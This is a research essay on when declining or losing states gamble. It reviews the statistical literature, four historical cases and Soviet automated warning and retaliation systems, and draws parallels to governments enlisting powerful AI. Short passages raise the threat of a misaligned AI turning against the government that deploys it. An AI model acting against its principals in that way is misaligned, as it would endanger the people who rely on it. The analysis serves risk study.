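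Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, come closer to measuring fear of decline. They argue that a test of preventive war needs to capture what leaders expected, so they built a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. In a given pair of states, the higher one state's expected chance of winning a future war, the more likely the other was to start a war against it now. This supports Fearon's view that the declining state attacks, rather than Organski's view that the rising one does. But the expectations come from the model, and real leaders may have had different ones. The probability of war can also remain low even when it rises, since most pairs of states don't fight in most years.

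Graham Allison's well-known count lists 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Critics mainly question how he chose the cases. A historian looking for dangerous rivalries will easily find those that led to famous wars, but may overlook a country that its neighbour overtook peacefully. If the list left out 20 peaceful cases, the true rate of war would be 33% instead of 75%. A reviewer for ISSF (2018), a forum for scholars of international security, calls Allison's warnings overdrawn and dangerous.

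### What declining powers usually do

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) counts a decline whenever a great power falls in the ranking by share of world output and stays at the lower rank for at least five years. This gives 18 declines since 1870. Because the cases were chosen by economic rank, they include declines whether or not they led to conflict.

*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary of research on declining great powers, reports that the declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of 18 cases. War broke out around the time the power fell in rank in only one to four of them. Declining powers were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Over five years, they cut their military personnel by 0.8%, while other great powers added 2.1%. Their military spending grew by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others.

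Six of the 15 retrenching states later regained their rank, and none of those that failed to retrench did. States with milder problems may have found it easier both to retrench and to recover, so this doesn't prove that retrenchment caused the recoveries. The wide ranges also show how much the results depend on judgement, even with so few cases. MacDonald and Parent later revised their list for a book. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019), a partisan commentary that favours retrenchment, reports that the new list has 16 declines and that the state kept its existing policies in only two of them.

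States that declined faster retrenched more. They gave up more of their risky commitments, and states with large declines signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number. This is the most surprising result, because sudden decline is the dangerous kind in Fearon's and Powell's models.

The two findings are compatible if most falls in rank are small by the models' measure. A country can drop from third to fourth place because a similar economy grew slightly faster, without facing any threat of conquest as a result. MacDonald and Parent's evidence is therefore reassuring about ordinary decline, but much less informative about a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

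Retrenchment might also make an untrusted AI more attractive. A government that is cutting its army and reducing its foreign commitments needs cheaper ways to defend what is left. It could count as cautious in these data while handing more of its defence to AI.

### Preventive attacks

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated how many of 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were preventive or pre-emptive. A war is pre-emptive rather than preventive if the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. Lindley assumed that a war was one or the other if a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. Between 19% and 33% of the wars met this condition, depending on the coding rules, and Lindley's best estimate is 29%.

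On average, these attackers had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while states that attacked to change the existing order had at least twice the power of their targets. Lindley sees some desperation in this. The finding seems to conflict with Levy's view that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals. But Lindley's data cannot separate preventive wars from attacks made to preempt an expected invasion, and many of the weak attackers may have been doing the latter.

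The 29% figure probably also overstates how often fear of decline was decisive. Levy knows of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war. A state that fears decline usually has other quarrels with its rival, and a dataset that gives each war a single label doesn't record them.

Attacks on a rival's weapons programme are a narrower test, but a closer parallel to attacks on a rival's AI programme. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Both were more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country building the weapons was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

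A rival's approaching breakthrough was therefore not enough by itself to prompt an attack. Governments reacted to who was about to get the weapon, much as competitors in the race models react to enmity. The study is limited because few such attacks have happened, and the record of what governments considered depends on which discussions became public.

### Leaders who are losing a war

Goemans's own data on leaders in interstate wars since the early nineteenth century fit his claim that moderately repressive regimes are the slowest to settle a losing war. The results of a later test in Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) did not fit the claim. Weisiger compared how long wars lasted and how many soldiers died in them, using 103 interstate wars since the defeat of Napoleon, grouped by the losing side's type of regime.

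Weisiger found that wars lost by moderately repressive states lasted about as long as those lost by full dictatorships, while wars lost by more democratic states were shorter and less deadly. If Weisiger is right, Goemans was too optimistic about dictators, and more losing leaders might gamble than Goemans's theory implies. The result also counts against Downs and Rocke's fear that elections drive leaders to prolong lost wars. But regime type is only a rough guide to what a leader expects to happen to him after a defeat.

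Other researchers have looked instead at leaders' responsibility for the war. In *Peace at What Price?* (2015), Croco argues that leaders who can be linked to the decision to fight are more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win. Civil wars follow the same pattern, and Prorok found that total defeat and major victory in these wars were both more likely under responsible leaders. Gambling should produce this spread of results, but so should refusing to make concessions, even without unusual risks on the battlefield.

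A leader responsible for a failing war may also be able to blame someone else, an option that Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) consider in *Solving the Decider's Dilemma*. An AI that had planned the failed campaign would be a convenient scapegoat, which gives a losing leader a further reason to enlist one.

Chiozza and Goemans (2011), in *Leaders and International Conflict*, studied more than 80 years of decisions to start conflicts. They found that leaders who feared removal by force, such as in a coup, were more likely to start a conflict, while those who expected to leave office in the regular way had little to gain from fighting. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, however, conclude that elected leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble when their risk of losing office rises. Both works concern how conflicts begin, so they apply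 to leaders in danger at home, whether or not their country is losing a war.

### Decline as a reason to fight on

Weisiger thinks that the longest and deadliest wars come from commitment problems, above all fear of decline. To test this, he measured how far the balance of power between the two sides had shifted in the ten years before each war. A war would score 0.5 if one side had fallen from twice its rival's strength to equality, and the median war scored 0.24. He then used a statistical model to predict how a typical war would differ between a small shift (the 10th percentile) and a large one (the 90th).

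| Predicted outcome | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of the war | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Chance that it lasts over a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Chance of over 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |

Wars that followed large shifts in power were harder to settle and more often ended with one side conquered. Armies in these wars were also more likely to use risky strategies of rapid manoeuvre, such as blitzkrieg. This is the best statistical evidence that fear of decline leads states to gamble, not only to fight. It also makes the two claims harder to separate, since a state that went to war because it feared decline may refuse to settle when it starts to lose.

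The result is statistically significant only when the analysis controls for other influences, such as terrain. The score is also the same whichever side is in decline. In 1980 Iraq was the side with reason to hurry, because revolution had weakened Iran and Iran would probably recover.

### Cases that never reach the data

Unlike wars, quiet declines mostly leave no records, so a study that starts from wars can make decline look far more dangerous than it is. If 10 of 100 declining states start a war, and so do 20 of 900 other states, then declining states start a third of the 30 wars, but 90% of declining states stay at peace. Only the second figure describes what a declining state is likely to do. Lindley's 29% is like the first figure, and MacDonald and Parent's one to four wars in 18 declines is like the second.

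The data on losing leaders have the same problem. Weisiger follows the usual rule of counting a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths, so a leader who gives in to a threat or after the first skirmish doesn't appear as a loser. The losing leaders in the data are therefore more stubborn than losing leaders in general.

States also avoid some of the most dangerous situations because they foresee them. Debs and Monteiro argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* that a state will not build a weapon that would suddenly shift the balance of power if its rivals can see the work, since they would attack first. Neither the shift nor the war then appears in the data, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that sudden shifts are harmless. If the state can hide its work, it may take the chance. Rivals who know this may attack on suspicion and hit a country that was building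 nothing. AI research may be harder for outsiders to observe than a nuclear reactor, which would make this second situation more likely.

Nearly all these studies infer a leader's fear from material indices, such as steel production, army size and economic output. Levy argues that the motive for preventive war lies in leaders' perceptions of decline, which such indices do not measure directly. Weisiger gives examples in which the indices and the perceptions differ widely. Before the Crimean War, Britain feared the decline that would follow if Russia captured Constantinople. Russia had not yet done so, so the index shows almost no shift. The index shows large shifts for some wars in Central America and South-East Asia, although there is no clear sign that anyone feared decline. In 1990, 60% of the American public saw economic competition from Japan as a critical threat, shortly before Japan's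 economy stagnated.

Indices that count output and armies would probably work less well for AI, because a rival's future AI system has neither to count, even if a government fears it.

### Base rates

A base rate is how often something happens in a whole group, before anyone considers the details of a particular case.

| Group | Grave outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Great powers that fell in rank (MacDonald and Parent) | War near the change in rank | 1–4 of 18 (6–22%) |
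| Pairs of great powers with an overtaking (Houweling and Siccama) | War between them in the same period | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| Rising powers that threatened a ruling one (Allison) | War | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Interstate wars (Weisiger) | One side fought until it was conquered | 21–35 of 103 (20–34%) |

The lowest range for declining powers is the most trustworthy guide to ordinary decline because its cases were chosen by economic rank alone. The higher figures describe rivalries between particular great powers, where the danger seems greater. No study isolates how often losing sides gamble. Conquest is a crude substitute because it includes small countries that a stronger army overran before they could negotiate, and leaves out leaders who gambled and then settled.

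On these figures, losing sides are far more common than declining great powers, though not obviously more reckless. MacDonald and Parent list about one decline every eight years, while Weisiger lists about one war every two years, not counting civil wars.

These rates do not transfer directly to AI. A preventive war is public and expensive, and it starts on a particular day. A government could hand power to an AI secretly and in small steps, without ever explicitly deciding to gamble, so enlisting an AI might be much more common than preventive war. But the danger that the AI would turn on its user could make it less common.

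The historical data also contain very few of the large, rapid shifts in power that worry AI analysts. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". Almost none of the leaders in these datasets expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within two years, so the record of slow declines may be a poor guide to how a leader in that position would act.

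Access also differs. Every government in these studies already had an army to gamble with, so the rates mainly reflect willingness to gamble and don't account for the chance of obtaining a capable AI.

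## Four historical cases: Germany 1914, Japan 1941, the United States 1945–1954, Iraq 1991

The four governments in these cases feared decline or defeat and had a drastic option. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 took it, while the United States between 1945 and 1954 and Iraq in 1991 did not. Records such as diaries, memoranda and minutes survive for all four, and they can show what leaders expected, which indices of steel production and troop numbers cannot.

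### Germany before 1914

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, but its generals thought its position against Russia would weaken over time. Russia was enlarging its army and building railways towards the German border, and expected to finish in about 1917. German war plans depended on defeating France while Russia was still mobilising, so a faster Russian mobilisation would ruin them.

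On 8 December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II met his military chiefs after learning that Britain would help France against a German attack. *The “War Council” (December 1912)*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the diary account of the meeting by Admiral Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, called war inevitable and said "the sooner, the better". Admiral Tirpitz said the navy would like to wait 18 months. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep worsening because Germany's opponents had the money to arm faster.

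Moltke still thought so in May 1914, when he told the foreign minister, Jagow, that Germany had to fight a preventive war while it could still win. Mental Floss's *WWI Centennial Moltke Calls War Without Delay* quotes him and reports that his deputy wrote much the same.

Germany had alternatives to war, such as spending more on its army, as it did in 1913, or trying to loosen the ties between its rivals. But in July 1914, after a Serb nationalist killed the heir to the Austrian throne, German leaders promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. On 1 August they declared war on Russia.

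Historians disagree about when Germany decided on war. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, John Röhl has argued that it did so in November 1912 and that the December council met to consider postponing the war. In an account from Cambridge University Press, the council postponed any general war until Germany had passed a huge army bill and widened a canal for its largest battleships, which would take until the summer of 1914. Tirpitz's 18 months ran out in June 1914, weeks before the war. Fritz Fischer and Imanuel Geiss point to a surge of articles in the German press warning that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany attacked first.

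The diary gives this theory only limited support. Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results". He complained that Moltke wanted war soon but had not proposed the obvious next step, an ultimatum to Russia or France. The chancellor did not attend, and Müller had to write to him afterwards about the press. The dates could be a coincidence, since a crisis in almost any year from 1912 to 1916 would have fallen near some military deadline.

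Whether the war was preventive is a separate question from whether Germany planned it in advance. In a discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Fischer overinterpreted his documents and that domestic troubles did not drive Germany to expand, but he still accepts the standard view that the war was preventive. Copeland and Stephen Schuker, writing in the same discussion, find his essay interesting but flawed.

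Moltke wanted war for at least 19 months before it began, which suggests that fear of decline was not enough by itself. He also needed a crisis and the consent of civilians. Those who had to approve the war may have thought it less risky than he did. According to *The First World War*, Moltke expected Britain to intervene, while the Kaiser and the political leadership did not.

The same book notes that senior soldiers in other countries also favoured fighting sooner rather than later. Most governments with such generals did not start a war, so a general's advice to fight early is weak evidence of what his government will do.

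### Japan under the oil embargo

Japan in 1941 was both strong and in trouble. Morton reports in *Japan's Decision for War* that its army had grown from 20 to 50 divisions since 1936 and that its navy was more powerful than the American and British Pacific fleets combined. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and could not win but was unwilling to withdraw. It also depended on oil that the United States, Britain and the Netherlands controlled.

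In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, from which they could attack Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japan's assets in the United States. The freeze, which the British and Dutch supported, left Japan unable to pay for American oil. Japanese leaders, who had not expected so sharp a reaction, asked their advisers how long the country could hold out.

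| Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board | The blockade would bring about Japan's collapse within two years |
| Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, to the Emperor | The fleet had oil for 18 months of war |
| Nagano, at the conference of 6 September | American forces would be very hard to oppose by the second half of 1942 |
| Naval estimates that historians often cite | Japan's fleet would fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% in 1944 |

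Morton reports that Nagano told the Emperor he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory before the oil ran out. Nagano advised leaving the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States. Army leaders were more optimistic about the oil and doubted that leaving the alliance would change American policy.

In the *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference* (1941), given to the Emperor and the government on 6 September, Nagano argued that if war was coming, Japan should fight soon. He was confident of winning a great naval battle close to home, but he said this would not end the war, because the United States would draw on its industry and fight on. Japan could not conquer the United States or break its will, and it most wanted to avoid a long war. He planned to seize bases and raw materials quickly and then hold them. After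 that, the result would depend on national strength and "the development of the world situation".

Written evidence like this distinguishes a gamble from overconfidence, because a commander set out the main reason Japan would lose, and his government attacked anyway. However, Nagano said that all his advice assumed war was unavoidable, and he urged the government to avoid it if it could. He argued that if Japan had to fight, it should fight early rather than late.

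The timetable made that distinction hard to keep. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), the September conference set the end of October as the target for finishing war preparations, while talks with Washington continued. In October, Prime Minister Konoe still thought a clearer Japanese offer might succeed, but War Minister Tojo saw no prospect of a settlement. JACAR records that the navy minister, whose view might have decided the matter, gave no clear opinion and left the decision to Konoe. Konoe resigned that month, Tojo replaced him, and the government formally chose war on 1 December.

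Japan could instead have withdrawn from China, the American condition for a settlement, but its military leaders would not consider it. It could also have tried to fight fewer enemies. One plan the army and navy discussed in August began in Malaya and bypassed the Philippines, in the hope of delaying American entry. The navy objected that this would leave American ships and aircraft beside Japan's supply line.

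It therefore matters how bad peace would have been for Japan. Suzuki spoke of a Japan too exhausted ever to recover, which is close to ruin. But Time wrote during the crisis that Japan had to move before its oil ran out "or renounce her imperialist ambitions". A country can survive giving up its empire, though the loss is great. Jeffrey Record, quoted in Citizendium's *Japanese decision for war in 1941*, concludes that both pride and the threat of economic destruction drove the decision. The case therefore supports Taliaferro's argument that leaders will take enormous risks to avoid losing status.

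Historians also dispute how much of the pressure on Japan came from American policy. Trachtenberg argues that Roosevelt deliberately provoked an unnecessary war with Japan to enter the war against Germany. Richard Betts, reviewing his work in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), calls this claim "hard to take". But even if Roosevelt meant to deter Japan, which is the more usual view, the embargo limited how long Japan could wait before acting.

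It also left Japan with a powerful fleet and enough oil to use it. An outside power might cut off a desperate government's supply of advanced chips to stop it from gambling on an AI. But if the government already has a usable system and enough computers to run it, the cutoff could make it gamble sooner.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States after 1945 is the closest precedent for a frontrunner about to lose its lead. It was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that this would not last. In January 1947 General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, said that the Soviet Union would have the bomb within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

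Even after that test, the American lead was large. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions.

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found several advocates of striking first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive nuclear war in a secret memorandum. General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, had argued that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force meant to destroy America, so attacking that force is self-defence. A government could use the same argument to treat a rival's AI laboratory as an act of war.

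The idea reached the White House through a scientific review. A board led by the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini and reported in December 1947 that the country had to be ready to strike before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider the change, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs so that he would notice them. In his covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal referred to atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack, which left it unclear who would fire first. Truman did not adopt the proposal.

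The public argument came in 1950, during the Korean War. On 25 August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Pace found in *What Are We Waiting For* that many Americans agreed, partly because they thought the atomic bomb guaranteed victory and had little idea how many bombs the country had or what the bombs could do. Anderson then called for preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him from his post. A week after Matthews spoke, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators" in a broadcast (Truman Library, 1950).

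Trachtenberg's essay *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) argues that such thinking was surprisingly widespread until 1954, and not confined to a few outspoken officers. His *Making Grand Strategy* (1999) summarises part of the argument. Trachtenberg points out that the stated aim of NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, was to push Soviet power back, though the paper is famous as a plan to contain it. The United States would build such an overwhelming military advantage that the Soviets would retreat without a fight. Paul Nitze, the paper's main author, later wrote of accepting greater risks of general war to achieve this.

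That policy fell short of preventive war, and the government never carried it out. The rearmament it needed took about two years, and by the time the United States had the advantage that NSC-68 called for, Truman was about to leave office. Eisenhower took over with that advantage but chose not to use it. He cut military spending, and by the end of 1954 his government had settled for a mainly defensive strategy.

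Preventive war still had supporters under Eisenhower. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union had a large force of hydrogen bombs. But in August Eisenhower told reporters that a war that left cities in ruins could hardly count as preventive, and by early 1955 his basic security policy ruled out preventive war.

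American leaders had several reasons to refuse, and the records do not show which was decisive. Truman and Eisenhower both objected on principle. The military case was also weak. The Harmon Report, a 1949 review for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but might strengthen the public's will to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe. American leaders also expected their own bombs to deter a Soviet attack, so they did not believe that losing the atomic monopoly meant destruction.

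How close the United States came to preventive war depends partly on how the term is defined. Betts criticises Trachtenberg for paying too little attention to the difference between preventive war and pre-emption. The same criticism applies to parts of Gentile's account. The Bikini board wanted to stop an enemy that was about to strike, which is less radical than attacking a country because it may be stronger in ten years. Jost Dülffer, another reviewer in Jervis and colleagues, thinks striking first was only ever a secondary option.

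The United States refused to attack the Soviet Union, but it responded to the loss of its lead by building a far more destructive weapon. In January 1950, five months after the Soviet test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue, although most of his scientific advisers on atomic energy had opposed a crash programme. The United States tested one in 1952. A hydrogen bomb cannot act against its owner as a misaligned AI could, so Truman's decision does not show that he would have accepted that danger. But it suggests that a frontrunner's refusal to start a war is poor evidence that it will slow the development of a technology.

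In hindsight, the fear of decline was exaggerated. *Ethical Realism*, in VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), says the Soviet Union was much weaker than it seemed and argues that its collapse vindicated the policy of waiting. Truman could not have known this in 1950, and the next four decades included several crises that might have ended in nuclear war.

### Iraq's unused chemical weapons

Iraq was clearly losing in February 1991. Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition had been bombing his forces since 17 January. The coalition's ground offensive began on 24 February and drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in about 100 hours.

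Saddam had chemical weapons and had used them before. His army had gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988. In the war over Kuwait he fired dozens of missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, all with conventional warheads. After the war, UN inspectors found that Iraq also had chemical warheads for its missiles, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had filled some warheads and bombs with biological agents.

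The most common explanation for his restraint is deterrence. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker wrote in his memoirs that he deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, although Bush had already decided against it. Some senior Iraqis said that fear of such a response had influenced them, but they said so years later and had reason to describe a military failure as prudence. Bush's warning also covered the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells anyway.

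Iraq held back partly because chemical weapons would have been of limited use on the battlefield. Coalition soldiers had masks and protective suits, and they moved too fast to be easy targets. Bombing had disrupted the communications and artillery Iraq needed for a large chemical attack. These problems mattered less for missiles aimed at cities, where a few chemical warheads could have caused panic even if they killed few people. Iraq's missile warheads were crude, but they did not need to work well to draw Israel into the war, which Saddam probably wanted.

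Saddam's wish to keep his regime in power seems the best explanation for that choice, and it overlaps with deterrence. Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used such weapons, the coalition would aim to remove its government as well as free Kuwait. If Saddam didn't use them, he could lose Kuwait and still rule Iraq. This fits Goemans's theory, in which a full dictator accepts a defeat he can survive to avoid a larger one. Saddam crushed the uprisings that followed the war and ruled for another 12 years.

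Saddam might have acted differently if the coalition had marched on Baghdad. Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that commanders had advance authority to launch chemical and biological missiles if a nuclear attack destroyed the capital. If that is true, Saddam had already handed over control of his most dangerous weapons for the one case in which he expected to lose everything. The war shows that a losing leader may refuse a terrible option when he has a way out, but it doesn't show what he would do without a way out.

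### Willingness, means and restraint

| Case | Willingness | Means | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The top general wanted war from at least 1912 | A strong army, but a plan that needed a quick victory | Civilian consent, until July 1914 |
| Japan | Leaders divided until October 1941 | A strong fleet with oil for 18 months | Doubts about a long war, which the deadline overrode |
| United States | Some officers and the navy secretary, but neither president | A large nuclear lead, but no way to protect Western Europe | Principle, military doubts and trust in deterrence |
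| Iraq | Prior use of gas, but not against the coalition | Chemical weapons of limited use in this war | A defeat that the regime could survive |

The most useful comparison is between Japan and the United States. Both governments expected a rival to grow stronger, and both had advisers who recommended acting before it was too late. Japan's leaders, who chose war, saw the alternative as exhaustion and humiliation under a blockade, while American leaders, who did not, saw a tense but tolerable peace. Iraq fits the same pattern, since Saddam expected to survive defeat. Germany fits it less well, because nobody was blockading it in 1914 and the harm its generals feared was still three years away.

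Advantage in weapons does not explain the choices. The United States had the greatest lead and held back, while Japan attacked an opponent with far more industry. Regime type does not explain them well either, because Iraq was the most repressive of the four and also held back. Nuclear weapons might explain them, since both cases of restraint came after 1945. But four cases are too few to separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of an acceptable peace.

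Four cases also provide almost no evidence of how common such gambles are. Even in a random sample of four, the chance of finding exactly two gambles would be about 15% whether the true rate was 20% or 80%. This sample is not random, because scholars study these famous cases for the wars that followed or the disasters that leaders avoided. The cases are not independent, either. Truman mentioned the miscalculation of "Hitler and the Japanese generals" in the same speech in which he rejected preventive war, and the memory of Pearl Harbor made American officers more afraid of a surprise attack.

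## The Soviet Union in the 1980s: a declining superpower automates warning and retaliation

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders believed that their country was falling behind. It had thousands of nuclear weapons, but its economy was in poor shape, its hold on Eastern Europe was weakening, and the United States was building more accurate missiles. The Soviet response included two automated systems. One was a computer model that compared Soviet and American strength. The other, Perimeter, was a way to retaliate if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders. Together they are the closest precedent for a strong state in decline handing some of its judgement to machines.

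### A score for Soviet power

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret report by the American President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board reviewed hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It found that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer judge the balance of power without a computer.

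The model rated the Soviet Union against the United States, which had a fixed score of 100. It contained more than 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the Politburo received regular reports.

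| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The actual score by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

Because the American score never changed, the Soviet score could fall even while the Soviet Union grew stronger. If Soviet power rose by 10% and American power by 25%, a Soviet score of 51 would drop to about 45. The model therefore measured relative decline, which is the dangerous kind in theories of preventive war.

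If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The report also includes a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of the score falling that low, but censors blacked out the claim's source. The Advisory Board found no sign that the model was connected to war plans or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results, so a low score could frighten Soviet leaders but could not start a war by itself.

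The model's greatest weakness was its reliance on KGB analysts' assumption that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The score measured only strength, but this assumption turned a low score into a warning of war. The Second World War was also a poor guide to nuclear deterrence, because a country with half its rival's economy can still deter an attack if enough of its missiles would survive one.

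Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about survival. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But that was still about 1,500 warheads, enough to devastate the United States.

The Advisory Board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because nearly all of them had trained as engineers. The model seemed to turn a confusing political question into a scientific measurement.

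### The search for signs of an attack

The model was part of an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new American government was preparing for war and might strike first. The KGB then ordered its stations abroad to look for evidence.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), which is based largely on East European archives, describes the signs they were to look for. These included unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, blood drives, the evacuation of museum collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

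The KGB's London officers mostly doubted that an attack was coming, but they sent Moscow the reports it wanted. Headquarters singled out a report on a local blood donor campaign for praise. The station also took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable, without naming the source. According to the Advisory Board, such reports made the leadership more anxious, which led it to demand more of them.

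Better computers would not have solved this problem, because the officers who supplied the data knew which answer their superiors expected. A government that used AI to analyse such reports could get the same false alarm faster, and it could seem more authoritative.

### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter addressed a different fear, that Soviet leaders would die before they could order a response. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missiles the United States deployed in West Germany in late 1983 cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about 8 minutes. But they overestimated the missiles' range, and the missiles could not have reached Moscow from there.

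Only the top leaders could release the codes that unlocked the missiles, and three successive leaders were old and ill. Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. The Advisory Board concluded that if the leadership failed to act in time, the Soviet arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless".

Colonel Valery Yarynich worked on the solution. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes Perimeter as "partially automatic" and says that it went on combat duty in 1985. Published accounts that draw on Yarynich's recollections give roughly this sequence:

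1. Senior officials switched the system on during a crisis. In peacetime it could not trigger a launch.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command.
4. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a small crew of officers in a deep bunker.
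5. The crew could then fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Blair (1993) wrote that these orders could bypass field commanders completely and that even missiles on trucks would fire automatically. The crew in the bunker might therefore have been the last people able to stop the launch.

David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race reports that Soviet planners considered but rejected a fully automatic version, in which no human would approve the launch. But *The dead hand* (Smith, 2009) describes interviews that raise the possibility that the working system needed no human approval. The interviews also revealed doubts about whether the system was reliable or ever fully deployed. Yarynich's account seems more trustworthy because he worked on the system, though as a designer he also has reason to present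 his work as careful.

A human crew was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because by the time the officers received authority to launch, they would have lost contact with the people best able to tell them that the sensors were wrong. They would have had to trust the machine or risk leaving a nuclear attack unanswered.

### Automation as a reason to wait

In a Wired magazine article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to stop Soviet leaders from launching too soon. A leader who knows that his country can retaliate after his death has less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

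To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a leader thinks that launching by mistake would be as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. If his forces have a 20% chance of retaliating after an attack, he should launch once he thinks the warning is more than about 56% likely to be real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90%, he should wait unless he is more than about 91% sure the warning is real. The benefit shrinks if Perimeter might itself launch by mistake.

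Soviet secrecy about the system fits this explanation. A retaliation machine can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that the system became an open secret in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. But it could calm Soviet leaders even if no one in Washington knew it existed. Its designers may therefore have seen handing some control to a machine as a way to reduce risk.

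### How frightened Moscow was in 1983

The dispute over Soviet fears centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983 to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. According to the Advisory Board, some Soviet units moved nuclear weapons from storage by helicopter, and air forces suspended all flights except intelligence missions for about a week. The Soviets also flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier exercises of this kind.

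The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how much. American intelligence had not detected any large-scale mobilisation. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, presents the Board's report as evidence that the war scare was real. A study published by the CIA (1997) also concludes that the Soviet alert and war scare probably reflected genuine fears. In December 1983, however, CIA analysts wrote that Moscow was "playing up" the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

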